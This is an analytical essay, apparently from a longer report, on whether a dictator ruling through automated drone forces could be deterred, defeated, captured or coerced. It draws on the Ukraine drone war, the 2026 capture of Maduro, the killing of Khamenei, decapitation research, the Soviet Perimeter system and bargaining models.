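Many dictators have kept their armies weak on purpose, because an army that can defeat an invader can also overthrow its ruler. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that this helps explain why some authoritarian states fight well while others waste good equipment. A ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion often promotes officers for loyalty, restricts realistic training and insists on making decisions himself. He also stops units from talking to each other, which makes it harder for officers to plot a coup but also to coordinate an attack.

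During Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, Saddam Hussein's precautions against his own officers made his army clumsy, although it had plenty of modern weapons. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed the precautions for some of his best units and let them train properly, and in 1988 those units won a series of battles.

An army of machines that obeyed only the ruler would spare him the choice between guarding against a coup and having an effective army. He could give it the best weapons without worrying that it would turn them on him. Once one machine had learned a skill, he could copy the software to all the others, and he could let them share everything they saw. He could also safely let software that had no ambitions decide how to carry out an order without waiting for approval, a freedom that a dictator afraid of coups denies his officers. Officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps told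 Ukrainian journalists that ground robots gave their junior officers this freedom by providing a shared live picture of the battle, according to Bidochko.

A small regime with automated forces might fight much better than its size and politics suggest, and it would have no frontline soldiers who could mutiny, as Niger's did.

Some of the old problem would return in a different form. A ruler who trusts nobody may insist that the machines fire only on his personal order, and an attacker could then paralyse them by cutting his link to them. If he lets them act alone, he has to be confident that they will not mistake a supply convoy for an invasion. He would still have to choose between loyalty and skill when hiring technicians. If he has spent years punishing people for bad news, he may not allow automated reports that his defences are poor.

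### What would still limit a small country

Population size would no longer limit a ruler who fought with machines, but he would need money to buy them and factories to replace them.

Many governments can afford the cheapest machines. Ukraine's defence ministry spent about 330 million dollars between January and the summer of 2026 on more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare systems, which frontline units ordered online. The average price was about 1,800 dollars. These purchases came through only one channel of supply, and the aircraft, radars and missiles that protect the drones' operators cost far more.

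Replacing lost machines is harder. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces also stopped more than 43,000 small battlefield drones that month. A regime that lost machines at a tenth of that rate would use up a stock of 20,000 in less than five months. Ukraine signed contracts for between 22,000 and 25,000 ground robots in the first part of 2026, depending on the report, and still did not have enough for swarms.

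According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), Russia expanded its drone assembly complex at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, by 340 hectares in one year, and a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of raw material for the carbon fibre in Russia's drones. Few small states could build on that scale, and a supplier in Beijing can stop deliveries to them.

A large territory lets a country keep its factories and command centres far from the enemy. Russia's drone factory at Alabuga is more than 1,000 kilometres from the front, and even that may no longer be enough, since Brovdi claims strikes more than 2,500 kilometres inside Russia. A small country has no distant rear. The Gambia is nowhere much more than 50 kilometres wide, so drones with a 20-kilometre reach could cover most of it from Senegalese soil. Its ruler might make the border deadly to cross, but Senegal could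 still attack his roads, power lines and workshops without crossing it.

### The arithmetic of mass

Whether a swarm gets through depends mostly on numbers. Suppose that an attacker sends 500 drones and the defender has 300 interceptors, small drones that fly into other drones. Each interceptor goes after one target and stops it with a probability of 0.8. On average the defender stops 300 × 0.8 = 240, and 260 get through. In general, if A drones attack and D interceptors each have a separate target, the number that get through is

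A − pD

where p is the chance that one interceptor succeeds. The table shows what happens when either side doubles its numbers.

| Attacking drones | Interceptors | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 240 | 260 |
| 500 | 600 | 480 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 760 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 520 |

The second row applies only if the defender can see which drones survive and has time to fire again. The first 500 interceptors stop 400 drones, and the remaining 100 stop 80 of the 100 survivors, so 20 get through. If there is no time for a second try, the defender has to launch all 600 interceptors at once, and 84 drones get through.

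Doubling the attack nearly triples the number of hits, because the defender has run out of interceptors and every additional drone gets through. To offset each extra drone, the defender needs 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 more interceptors, and can afford to keep up only if an interceptor costs less than 0.8 times as much as the drone it stops. If both sides double, the same 52 per cent of drones get through, but hits rise from 260 to 520. The country has no more power stations than before, so equal growth on both sides favours the attacker.

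The attacker can also choose where to strike. If the defender has to split 300 interceptors equally between three cities, and all 500 drones go to one of them, the defender stops only 80. A small country has an advantage here, since the same interceptors may be able to protect the whole country.

Ukraine's interception rates are close to the 0.8 in the example. Its forces stopped about 83 per cent of more than 1,900 long-range drones and decoys in the last full week of November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. In October they stopped 4,859 of 6,473 attack drones, or 75 per cent, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). But these rates are for the whole defence, including interceptors, guns, missiles, jamming and aircraft. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, Ukraine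 would need two attempts at every drone to stop 75 per cent, and three to stop 87.5 per cent. A regime that planned on one interceptor per drone could therefore stop far fewer drones than it expected.

### An arms race measured in months

Neither side's advantage lasted long in 2026. Ukrainian interceptor drones flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched about 2,500 drones in a single week that month, but its attacks then declined. It responded with jet-powered drones, which existing interceptors struggled to catch, launching about 350 in June and about 1,500 in July. The share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell again. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this.

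Ukraine had been stopping around 95 per cent of conventional Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design. It stopped nearly 60 per cent of Geran-4s, one of the jet models, over three months, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones*. Its interception rate for all jet drones rose from 66 per cent in October to 77 per cent in one week of late November. In that week, 255 jet drones still got through, compared with roughly 70 drones of all other types, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

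In the invented example, a faster drone that cut the interceptors' success rate from 0.8 to 0.6 would let 320 drones through instead of 260. The defender would need 400 interceptors instead of 300 to stop as many drones as before, and might not find that out until the first raid. A small regime without foreign wars could not learn this gradually, so it would have to rely on simulations, spies, or AI good enough to design new weapons as quickly as its enemies could.

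Air defence still depends partly on fighter pilots, who could defect with their jets or bomb the dictator's palace. Ukraine's General Staff says fighter jets play a significant role in shooting down the faster drones.

A powerful attacker would use missiles as well as drones. In October Ukraine shot down 11 ballistic missiles, 14 Kh-101 cruise missiles and 12 Kalibrs, but the defence ministry's list doesn't give the number launched, so it doesn't show what share got through. The General Staff says it needs more modern weapons against ballistic missiles, and Ukraine is short of the interceptor missiles it already uses. Cheap interceptor drones are too slow to stop ballistic or cruise missiles. American forces also got past Venezuela's air defences to seize Maduro, although those defences were conventional and had human crews.

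An air campaign would need to get only a few weapons through the defences. If the regime's AI ran in two or three data centres, a handful of missiles might do more damage than hundreds of small drones.

### Whether drones favour the defender

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that drones may favour offence because a swarm costs less to build than to stop. The kill zone in Ukraine suggests that they favour defence, at least on land, because they endanger anyone who moves in the open, as an invader must. NATO officials say that Russia has been accepting heavier losses while gaining less territory.

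In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues studied the fighting in western Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected three popular claims: that drones favour the attacker, that they make weak states a match for strong ones, and that they end close combat. They described air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders, won by the side that is better at both hiding and finding. Air defences and jamming can defeat drones, which need support from other forces.

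Events since then count against part of this argument. Small drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, and tanks have become rare at the front, which is close to a revolution in how armies fight. But armies are still competing to hide and to find each other. Fog helped Russian troops hide when they attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November, and the Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*.

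Attackers can also advance through a kill zone if they prepare well enough. Zelenskyy says that Ukrainian offensives retook more than 800 square kilometres in 2026 and that one included an assault through 15 kilometres of underground passage, according to *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground* (2026) from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media. The Third Army Corps claims 277 square kilometres for its own operation, Vivaldi. It used jammers to limit Russian drones during the advance and heavy drones to carry robots behind Russian lines. These are one side's claims. The areas are small compared with Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometres, but they would be large in the Gambia, which covers about 11,000.

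The claim about weak and strong states matters most to a small regime, and Ukraine's experience supports it only partly. Ukraine has held off a much larger opponent, with drones doing a growing share of the fighting. But it is one of the largest countries in Europe, with a huge army, its own arms industry and wealthy allies. A regime with none of these would rely on drones alone, the situation Calcara and colleagues thought least promising.

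In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides have more of a weapon, rather than whether the weapon favours attack or defence. In their simple model of a ground invasion, growth in both forces helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Suppose, for example, that a regime has 100 kilometres of border to defend and each drone unit can cover 5 kilometres. With 10 units, half the border is open. If both sides then add a few units, the attacker gains, because it can send all its new units through a gap while the defender's new units cover only a little more ground. With 20 units, the defender covers the whole border, and the attacker has to fight its way through wherever it goes. If both sides keep adding units after that, the defence thickens everywhere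 and breaking through gets harder.

The calculation for air attack does not have this turning point, because an attacking drone does not need a gap and its targets do not move. If both calculations are roughly right, a large automated force would protect a regime much better against invasion than against bombardment. Enlarging the force would make the country harder to occupy, but might not make its power supply and data centres any harder to destroy.

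Attackers would also have large numbers of machines and could accept losing them. Russia has kept attacking through the kill zone despite losing tens of thousands of soldiers a month. A wealthy attacker could send robots instead, use them to find the defending drones and their bases, and send soldiers only once resistance weakened. The 28 robots at Lyman may have been a small, unsuccessful version of this. Nobody has yet tried it on the scale of an invasion.

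### One flaw in every machine

Machines that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, and an enemy who finds one flaw may be able to use it against all of them. Soldiers' reactions vary more, with some panicking, some disobeying and some fighting on after everyone else has surrendered.

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 machines, and an enemy has a one in ten chance of disabling all the machines of any given design through a cyber-attack. If the machines all share one design, the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing them all. If he has ten designs with 100 machines each, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, he still loses 100 machines on average, but his chance of losing at least half the force falls to about 1 in 600.

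Ukraine's 550 models of ground robot make repairs difficult, but the variety gives some protection because a flaw in one model may not affect the others. An army with few human members would be under strong pressure to give up this variety, since identical machines are far easier for other machines to build and maintain. Even different designs may share a radio network, a type of chip or the AI model that gives the orders, so one flaw could still disable many of them at once.

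Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, partly so that no single company can build a hidden loyalty into all of it. Using several suppliers would also protect a dictator against foreign hackers, but he might not want them. If he has just seized power with one company's machines, he probably trusts or owns that company, and each new supplier would add people who could betray him.

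AI is also getting better at finding software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well new models can hack. These hacking skills would matter less against a military drone designed to work without any connection, because it would be harder to reach than an office network.

Better AI could also help the ruler, because he can use it to find and repair flaws in his own systems before an attacker finds them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyber-attacks follows the same pattern as their model of invasion. When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, which helps the attacker, but as both search more thoroughly, the defender comes to find most of the flaws before the attacker does. That would reassure a ruler whose AI was as good as his enemies', but one who had seized a poor country and bought his machines abroad would be searching with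 weaker tools than the states that wanted to remove him.

A cyber-attack could therefore decide a war without helping to prevent one. A foreign government that found a flaw in the ruler's machines would keep it secret, since he could repair it as soon as he learned of it. He would go on believing that his defences worked, and so would every other government considering an attack.

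## Could the ruler simply be captured or killed?

An attacker that can reach the person in command may not have to defeat the machines. On 3 January 2026 American commandos took Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, out of Caracas without fighting most of his army. Eight weeks later American and Israeli bombs killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Both governments survived because other officials could take over, but a regime of one person might have nobody to do so.

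### The raid on Caracas

The Americans spent about five months preparing. The CIA had a team inside Venezuela from August, as well as stealth drones and a source who could get close to Maduro, according to *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in *The Boston Globe*. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said the Americans learned where Maduro lived and travelled, what he ate and what pets he kept. Commandos rehearsed on a model of his house. The United States gathered a dozen ships and more than 15,000 military personnel in the region, and by the end of the year military analysts thought the only question was when it would attack.

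President Trump gave the final order at 10:46 p.m. on 2 January, after several days of bad weather. Roughly 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases and ships. *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, a CSIS analysis of satellite images, found that they hit only enough of Venezuela's missile batteries and radars to open a corridor for helicopters and ignored many others. The aircraft also destroyed a vehicle depot, probably an armoured battalion's, at Fort Tiuna, the military complex where Maduro was staying. The helicopters carried more than 200 lightly armed special operations troops, whom armoured vehicles could have overrun.

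The defenders fired on the helicopters as they reached the compound at 2:01 a.m. and hit one of them. Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, tried to get into a steel-reinforced room. Trump, who watched from his club in Florida, said Maduro reached the door but could not close it. By 4:29 a.m. both captives were on an American warship.

No Americans died, and about half a dozen were injured. CSIS put the death toll at about 75. Venezuela's defence ministry counted 83, according to a *Guardian* article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At least two of the dead were civilians, including a woman killed when an American anti-radar missile exploded near a block of flats.

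The dead also included 32 Cuban special forces soldiers who served as Maduro's bodyguards. Like the Russians in Niger, they were foreigners with little reason to change sides. Their loyalty did not save him, apparently because the attack surprised them and the Americans brought far more firepower.

### Why the defences failed

Much of the failure was human. Venezuelan crews had left their missile launchers in the open without camouflage, although everyone expected an attack. CSIS blames undemanding training, corruption, low morale and the promotion of cronies, which are common results of a ruler's precautions against coups. Headquarters also reacted too slowly. In *Absolute Resolve*, Blanco Paz attributes the failure of the Russian-made systems to electronic interference and their own limitations, and adds that American forces destroyed the army's main communications nodes and backup antennas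 around the capital.

Automated defences could avoid some of these mistakes. Software could move the launchers every night, set out decoys and fire without waiting for an officer to respond. Helicopters are slow, and a few hundred small drones around the compound might have brought down enough of them to ruin the raid.

But jamming would work on machines too, and an attacker could still concentrate on one corridor. A radar gives away its position when it transmits, whether a person or a machine operates it. A power cut could weaken automated defences more than it weakened Venezuela's, since a bodyguard with a rifle can fight in the dark without recharging. The Americans seem to have considered backup power, because the images show a fire near the bunkers in a building that probably housed emergency generators.

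Nobody outside the American government knows how much hackers contributed to the raid. Trump said that the lights in Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and people briefed on the raid told the *New York Times* that a cyber operation had cut the power. Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote *Layered Ambiguity* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, thinks the evidence allows several explanations. Venezuela gets 70 to 80 per cent of its electricity from one dam, and its grid had been failing for years. The Americans also had jammers, and graphite bombs, which disable power grids. Hurel argues that bombing is more dependable than hacking once an operation is under way, and that hackers are more useful for reconnaissance and for causing confusion at the start. Even if hackers caused the blackout, she writes, the mission depended on disabling the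 air defences, which jammers and missiles could do without a blackout.

Even less is known about the part AI played. On 13 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that American forces had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through the data company Palantir. Reuters could not verify this. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an Axios report that Anthropic then contacted Palantir with concerns about how the military had used the model. Claude may have summarised documents or done something much closer to the fighting. AI could plausibly help sort months of drone footage and intercepted messages, but the raid provides no evidence that it made Maduro easier to find, and the human source may have mattered more.

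A ruler with an automated force would have fewer servants, guards and officials for the CIA to recruit. But the few who remained would know a great deal about him, and he would still have to eat, sleep and see a doctor.

### The vice-president takes over

Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president on 5 January by order of Venezuela's supreme court, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). Washington may have planned for this. *Who Will Rule Iran if the United States Kills Khamenei?* (2026), published by Middle East Forum, an American advocacy think tank, mentions contacts with her before the capture. CSIS analysts suggest that the pilots may have spared the regular army because the next government would need it to keep order. Trump warned that if Rodríguez did not do what was right she would pay "a very big price, probably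 bigger than Maduro".

Eleven months later Rodríguez was still in office. Her government had made an oil agreement with the United States, begun talks with the opposition and passed an amnesty law that, by its own figures, benefited almost 9,000 people. More than 1,000 people left prison through the amnesty and a review of other cases, according to Crónica's *Delcy Rodríguez presenta agenda de reformas para Venezuela* (2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado came home on 25 October after ten months abroad. In an interview reported in The Rio Times' *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July* (2026), she said she could move freely in the streets, which had been unthinkable a few months earlier. But she also said the state still watched everyone, held more than 400 political prisoners and ran torture centres.

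As of 3 December, Venezuela had not set an election date, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). Washington wanted the country to renew its supreme court, then its electoral council, after which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant and start a six-month period for calling a vote. The State Department expected her to do so in 2027, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). Her brother Jorge, who heads the National Assembly and negotiates for the ruling movement, promised that day to accept the result of any constitutional election but proposed no date.

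A raid of less than three hours quickly changed Venezuela's relations with Washington but left the same political movement in charge. The threat of a second raid could work because Rodríguez had something to lose and commanded officials who would carry out her promises.

### Panama and Iran

The United States needed an invasion to remove Panama's ruler, General Manuel Noriega, 36 years before it captured Maduro. American prosecutors had charged Noriega with drug trafficking. On 20 December 1989 about 27,000 American troops, roughly half already based in Panama, attacked his forces. They defeated his army within days but could not find him. On 24 December he took refuge in the Vatican's embassy, and he surrendered on 3 January 1990. Twenty-three American service members and several hundred Panamanians died, although estimates of Panamanian deaths vary widely.

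Panama had a replacement for Noriega ready. Guillermo Endara had won an election in May, by independent observers' count, but Noriega had annulled it. Endara took the oath on an American base as the invasion began, and his government then abolished the army. CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States’ Iran Problem*, by Jon Alterman, includes Panama among the successes because the country has since flourished and its democracy has grown stronger. Much of that success came from abolishing the army as well as removing Noriega.

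In June 2025 Israel killed much of Iran's military leadership. One strike hit a meeting where commanders from the aerospace branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, were discussing how to retaliate. It killed the branch's chief and at least seven others, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Trump reportedly told Israel not to kill Khamenei, but on 28 February 2026 American and Israeli forces bombed his compound and killed him.

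Killing Khamenei did not bring down Iran's regime, although Fortune (2026) described him as having the final say on all major policies and no known successor. Iran had a provisional leadership council by the next day, according to DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026), and on 8 March a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba. The Institute for European Policymaking's *Decapitation Without Collapse* explains that Iran has many overlapping centres of power and had been preparing for a transition since the war of the previous June. Khamenei was also 86, so his officials already had good reason to plan for his death.

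The main change under the new leader may have been the Guards' tighter grip on the state, which Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, considers more important than the succession. Judging the outcome against American aims is hard because, as Rajan (2026) notes in *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime*, those aims shifted between the nuclear programme, the missiles and the liberation of the Iranian people.

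### What researchers have found

Killings of national leaders are common enough to study statistically. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) covers attempts on the lives of world leaders between 1875 and 2004, and compares those that succeeded with those that failed, because the difference is often luck. Hitler survived a bomb in Munich in 1939 because he left the hall thirteen minutes before it exploded. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, since trouble in a country can cause both the attempt and whatever follows.

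Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008) reports 298 assassination attempts on national leaders, of which 59 succeeded. A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. NBER's summary of the research, *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), reports no comparable effect when the victim was a democratic leader. This fits the idea that the individual leader matters more in a dictatorship because institutions matter less.

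The finding is encouraging for an attacker, but a 13-point increase still leaves many countries unchanged, and assassins failed four times out of five. Many of the attempts were by lone gunmen and domestic plotters. A killing by a foreign air force may have different effects, since it can rally people around the regime and usually comes with a war.

Jenna Jordan, a scholar at Georgia Tech, found that older, larger and more institutionalised armed groups survive the loss of a leader better than small, young ones, according to African Eye Report's *The War in Iran*. Patrick Johnston, who studied counterinsurgency campaigns, found more evidence than Jordan did that killing leaders can help end a conflict.

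A new small regime would have hardly any institutions, so on Jordan's pattern it should collapse easily. But she studied militant groups made up of people, and her finding may not apply to a government whose fighters are machines.

### Removing a government of one

Alterman argues that systems outlive leaders because leaders preside over networks of people who have everything to lose, and who use their money and guns to stay in power when a vacuum opens. This describes the Revolutionary Guards well but fits a regime ruled by automated forces poorly, because the ruler has replaced the generals and police chiefs who would otherwise want to save it. Replacing them protects him from a coup, but it may leave no one to carry on the regime if he is captured or killed.

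The outcome would depend on how he had set up command of his machines. If they accepted orders only from him, they might stop working when he died, or they might keep following his last orders. If control depended on a password or a device, the first person to get hold of it could take over the country, whether that was a technician, a relative or the commander of the foreign troops who had killed him.

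After removing the ruler, the attackers might find nobody like Rodríguez to threaten. Washington got results in Caracas by frightening somebody who could give orders, and an automated regime might have no such person left. Soon after a coup, outsiders could restore the elected leaders, as in Panama. But after machines had collected the taxes and patrolled the streets for twenty years, hardly anyone in the country might know how to govern it.

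### Hiding and naming heirs

A ruler who had watched the raid on Caracas would try to make himself harder to find. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since he took office, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Officials cite security for his absence, and reports say he was seriously injured in the strike that killed his father. He governs through written messages. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* reports that his website described a meeting with commanders in October, but offered no independent confirmation of his health.

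Hiding has kept Khamenei alive for nine months, if he is still alive, but it has also weakened his authority somewhat. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that communicating with him is difficult. Reinhard Schulze, a German scholar of Islam, believes that about six men make the main decisions and use Khamenei's name to justify them, according to Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026). He adds that nobody can verify whether Khamenei decides anything himself.

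An automated force would make it easier for a ruler to govern from hiding, because machines can verify his orders by digital signature. For the same reason, an aide who stole the signing key could rule in his place without anyone, including the army, noticing. The ruler would also have to keep sending orders, and each message would give foreign intelligence services something to trace.

Heirs protect the regime rather than the ruler. Suppose that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of killing any one person on the first night. A ruler without heirs falls with that probability. If he has three heirs in separate places, and the four chances are independent, the attacker kills them all with a probability of

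0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

so the regime has an 87 per cent chance of keeping at least one person in command. The calculation fails if the heirs meet, as the Iranian commanders did in June 2025. In February 2026 Israel tried to kill Khamenei's sons along with him, according to Axios' *Iranian state media confirms Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead* (2026), and one survivor was enough.

Naming an heir is risky because the heir gains from the ruler's death. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem, and it is one reason why many dictators refuse to name a successor. Software could partly solve it. The ruler could store a name that the machines would reveal only when he died, so that even the heir did not know. He could still announce that an heir existed, so attackers would know that killing him would not leave the regime without a ruler. But if they killed him anyway, somebody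 with no experience of command would take over the country in the middle of an attack.

### Orders that outlast the ruler

Iran prepared its military to fight without its leaders. Soon after Khamenei's death, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran had spent two decades studying American wars in neighbouring countries and that bombing the capital had no effect on its ability to fight (The National, 2026). The Truth International reported that each commander had named successors and that the Guards had given more authority to officers two or three ranks below the top.

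The officers did not always choose the targets their government wanted. After a strike on a port in Oman, which had been friendly to Iran, Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice" and that units were acting on general instructions given in advance. NDTV's *Oman Not Our Choice* includes a caution from the Associated Press that this could be an excuse, since Iran was trying to calm its neighbours. Either way, he could blame the army and ask it to be more careful.

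Machines would carry out standing orders more literally. A ruler could tell them to defend the border, arrest anyone who gathered in the streets and attack any foreign soldier, and they could do so for as long as they had power and spare parts. Iranian officers can hold their fire when they see that a war is ending, but software would do that only if its designers had defined what the end of a war looks like, or if it had enough judgement to recognise one. A ruler who feared betrayal might not want it to have that judgement.

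An attacker that had planned a short operation could kill the ruler on the first night and then face months of fighting against his army, with nobody on the other side able to negotiate.

### Automatic retaliation

The ruler could go further and arrange for his death to set off an attack on the country responsible. The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on information from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet missile forces who had worked on the system.

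Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they had time to order a counter-attack, so they built Perimeter, a system that went into service in 1985. It stayed inactive until the high command switched it on in a crisis, which gave advance permission to launch. A few officers in a deep bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with the leadership and evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they had both, they were to launch special rockets that would fly across the country and radio the launch order to the nuclear missiles below. Designers also considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet leadership rejected it.

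Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer in one respect, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate if he was killed did not have to fire at the first alarm, which might be false. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not deter the United States.

A small regime would have trouble copying this. Its weapons would probably be long-range drones or cyber-attacks rather than thousands of nuclear warheads. It would also need a reliable sign that an enemy had killed the ruler. Nuclear explosions are hard to mistake for anything else, but a ruler can fall silent because he is ill or his radio is broken.

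Suppose that he has to enter a code every day, and that he misses it for some innocent reason once in 10,000 days. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is

1 − 0.9999^3650 ≈ 0.31

or almost one in three. If the system also requires signs of an attack on the palace, and sensors report one wrongly on one day in 10,000, the chance that both errors fall on the same day at some point in those ten years drops to about 1 in 27,000. That assumes the errors are independent, and a fire or an earthquake could cause both at once. Adding conditions also gives the attacker ways round them. Poison would not trip the sensors, and soldiers who took the ruler alive could make him enter the code.

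Such a ruler could rely less on a human crew to retaliate than Soviet generals could. Perimeter's officers would have been avenging a country that had just suffered a nuclear attack. Few people would start a war for a dead dictator who had trusted none of them, and most would try to make a deal, as Maduro's colleagues did. The ruler would therefore be tempted to adopt the fully automatic version that the Soviet leaders rejected.

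### Who could order the machines to stop

In August 1945 Emperor Hirohito announced on the radio that Japan had accepted the Allies' terms, and several million soldiers across Asia stopped fighting. American officials kept him on the throne partly because they thought Japanese people would obey him. One lieutenant, Hiroo Onoda, went on fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. He dismissed leaflets and newspapers as tricks and surrendered only after his former commander travelled to the island and cancelled his orders in person.

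An automated force with standing orders could behave like Onoda. If its designers feared hackers, they would have built it to ignore any message that did not carry the ruler's authority, including a true message that he was dead. The better he protected his machines from being taken over, the harder it would be for anyone to call them off, though several people might still be able to.

| Who | How they could stop the machines | What could prevent it |
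|---|---|---|
| The captured ruler | Gives the order himself, perhaps in return for exile | He refuses, or enters a code that starts an attack |
| An heir | Takes over command and surrenders | The heir prefers to fight, or died in the same strike |
| The supplier | Sends new software, or withholds parts | The ruler has shut the supplier out |
| Technicians | Cut the power to data centres and charging stations | The machines guard those sites |
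| The lawful president | Takes the oath, if the software recognises the office | The ruler removed that feature |
| The attackers | Use stolen codes or a flaw they have kept secret | The ruler found the flaw first |

If only the ruler can order the machines to stop fighting, the attackers have to take him alive. That is harder than killing him, because missiles may be able to hit a compound defended by drones even if helicopters can't land there. Maduro offered oil before his capture and had little left to bargain with afterwards. A captured ruler whose machines were still fighting would have a great deal to bargain with, and he might ask to be returned to power in exchange for stopping them.

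A ruler could also give his orders an expiry date, so that the machines shut down unless he renewed them every month. That would spare his country an endless war after his death, and it would limit the damage from a mistake. But any attacker who learned of it would know that killing him and waiting a month was enough.

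## Would threats work against such a ruler, or for him?

Governments that want a ruler gone usually try to frighten him into leaving before they use force, because a threat that works costs far less than a raid or an invasion. The ruler of an automated regime would make threats too, to keep foreign armies out or to win concessions from his neighbours. Whether either kind of threat works depends on what its target thinks will happen if he ignores it.

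### Demands and deadlines

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why it is usually harder to make someone act than to stop him from acting. A state that wants to deter can prepare its defences, announce what it will do to an attacker, and wait indefinitely. An enemy who stays at home can say he never meant to attack. A state that wants to compel has to start something, such as a blockade, and keep it going until the other side gives in. It also needs a deadline, because a demand without one is easy to ignore. And it has to promise that the pressure will stop if the other side complies, since otherwise there is no reason to comply.

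In the Gambia, the pressure acted on generals and ministers as well as on Jammeh. Against an automated regime, it would have to act on the ruler himself. Sanctions, for example, often aim to impoverish officers and businessmen so that they turn on their leader, but a ruler who needs neither group can let them become poor. Outsiders can still threaten what he cares about, including his life, freedom, family, money abroad and machines. The capture of Maduro has probably made threats against a ruler's freedom more believable.

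A ruler who governs alone is easier to coerce in one respect, because nobody else can stop him from giving in. On the night of 14 August 1945, a group of Japanese officers occupied the Imperial Palace and searched for the recording of Hirohito's surrender speech, hoping to prevent its broadcast. They didn't find it, but their attempt shows how subordinates can obstruct a settlement their leader has accepted. A ruler without subordinates could settle in one telephone call, and outsiders would need to guarantee the safety of only a few people.

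Suppose that a ruler values staying in power at 100, a safe exile at 40, and death or prison at nothing. Let s be the chance that the promise of a safe exile holds, and p the chance that outsiders remove him by force if he refuses. He does better by leaving if

s × 40 > (1 − p) × 100

If he trusts the promise completely, he leaves when p is above 0.6. If he thinks there is an even chance that his hosts will betray him, he leaves only when p is above 0.8.

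The value of p is the chance that outsiders carry out their threat multiplied by the chance that they succeed. Against an army ready to desert, both might be 0.9, which makes p 0.81, and the ruler leaves even if he only half trusts the offer. If automated defences cut the chance of an attack to 0.7 and its chance of success to 0.6, p falls to 0.42, and he stays even if he trusts the offer completely. Outsiders would then have to offer him an exile worth more than 58. They might have to offer even more, because a ruler who has no reason to fear a coup can expect to rule longer, which makes staying worth more than 100.

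### A bargain he could not enforce

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so wasteful. Suppose that a ruler and his enemies are in dispute over something worth 100. If they went to war, he would have a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. He can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting, and his enemies can expect 60 − 10 = 50. Any settlement that gives him between 30 and 50 is better for both sides than war.

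One of Fearon's explanations for why they might still fight is that each side knows its own strength better than the other does, and has reason to exaggerate it. Automated forces could make this uncertainty worse. Satellite images can show how many tanks a country has, but the quality of a drone's software may be hard to judge until the drone is used in combat, so two governments could honestly disagree about who would win.

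Another is the commitment problem, which is especially severe when the sides are bargaining over something that is itself a source of strength, such as a hill that overlooks a city. The ruler's machines are also a source of strength. Suppose he accepts a settlement worth 40 that requires him to destroy half his drones. His chance of winning a war then falls from 40 per cent to 20. His enemies can now expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so they would rather attack than let him keep more than 30, and he can no longer make them honour the settlement.

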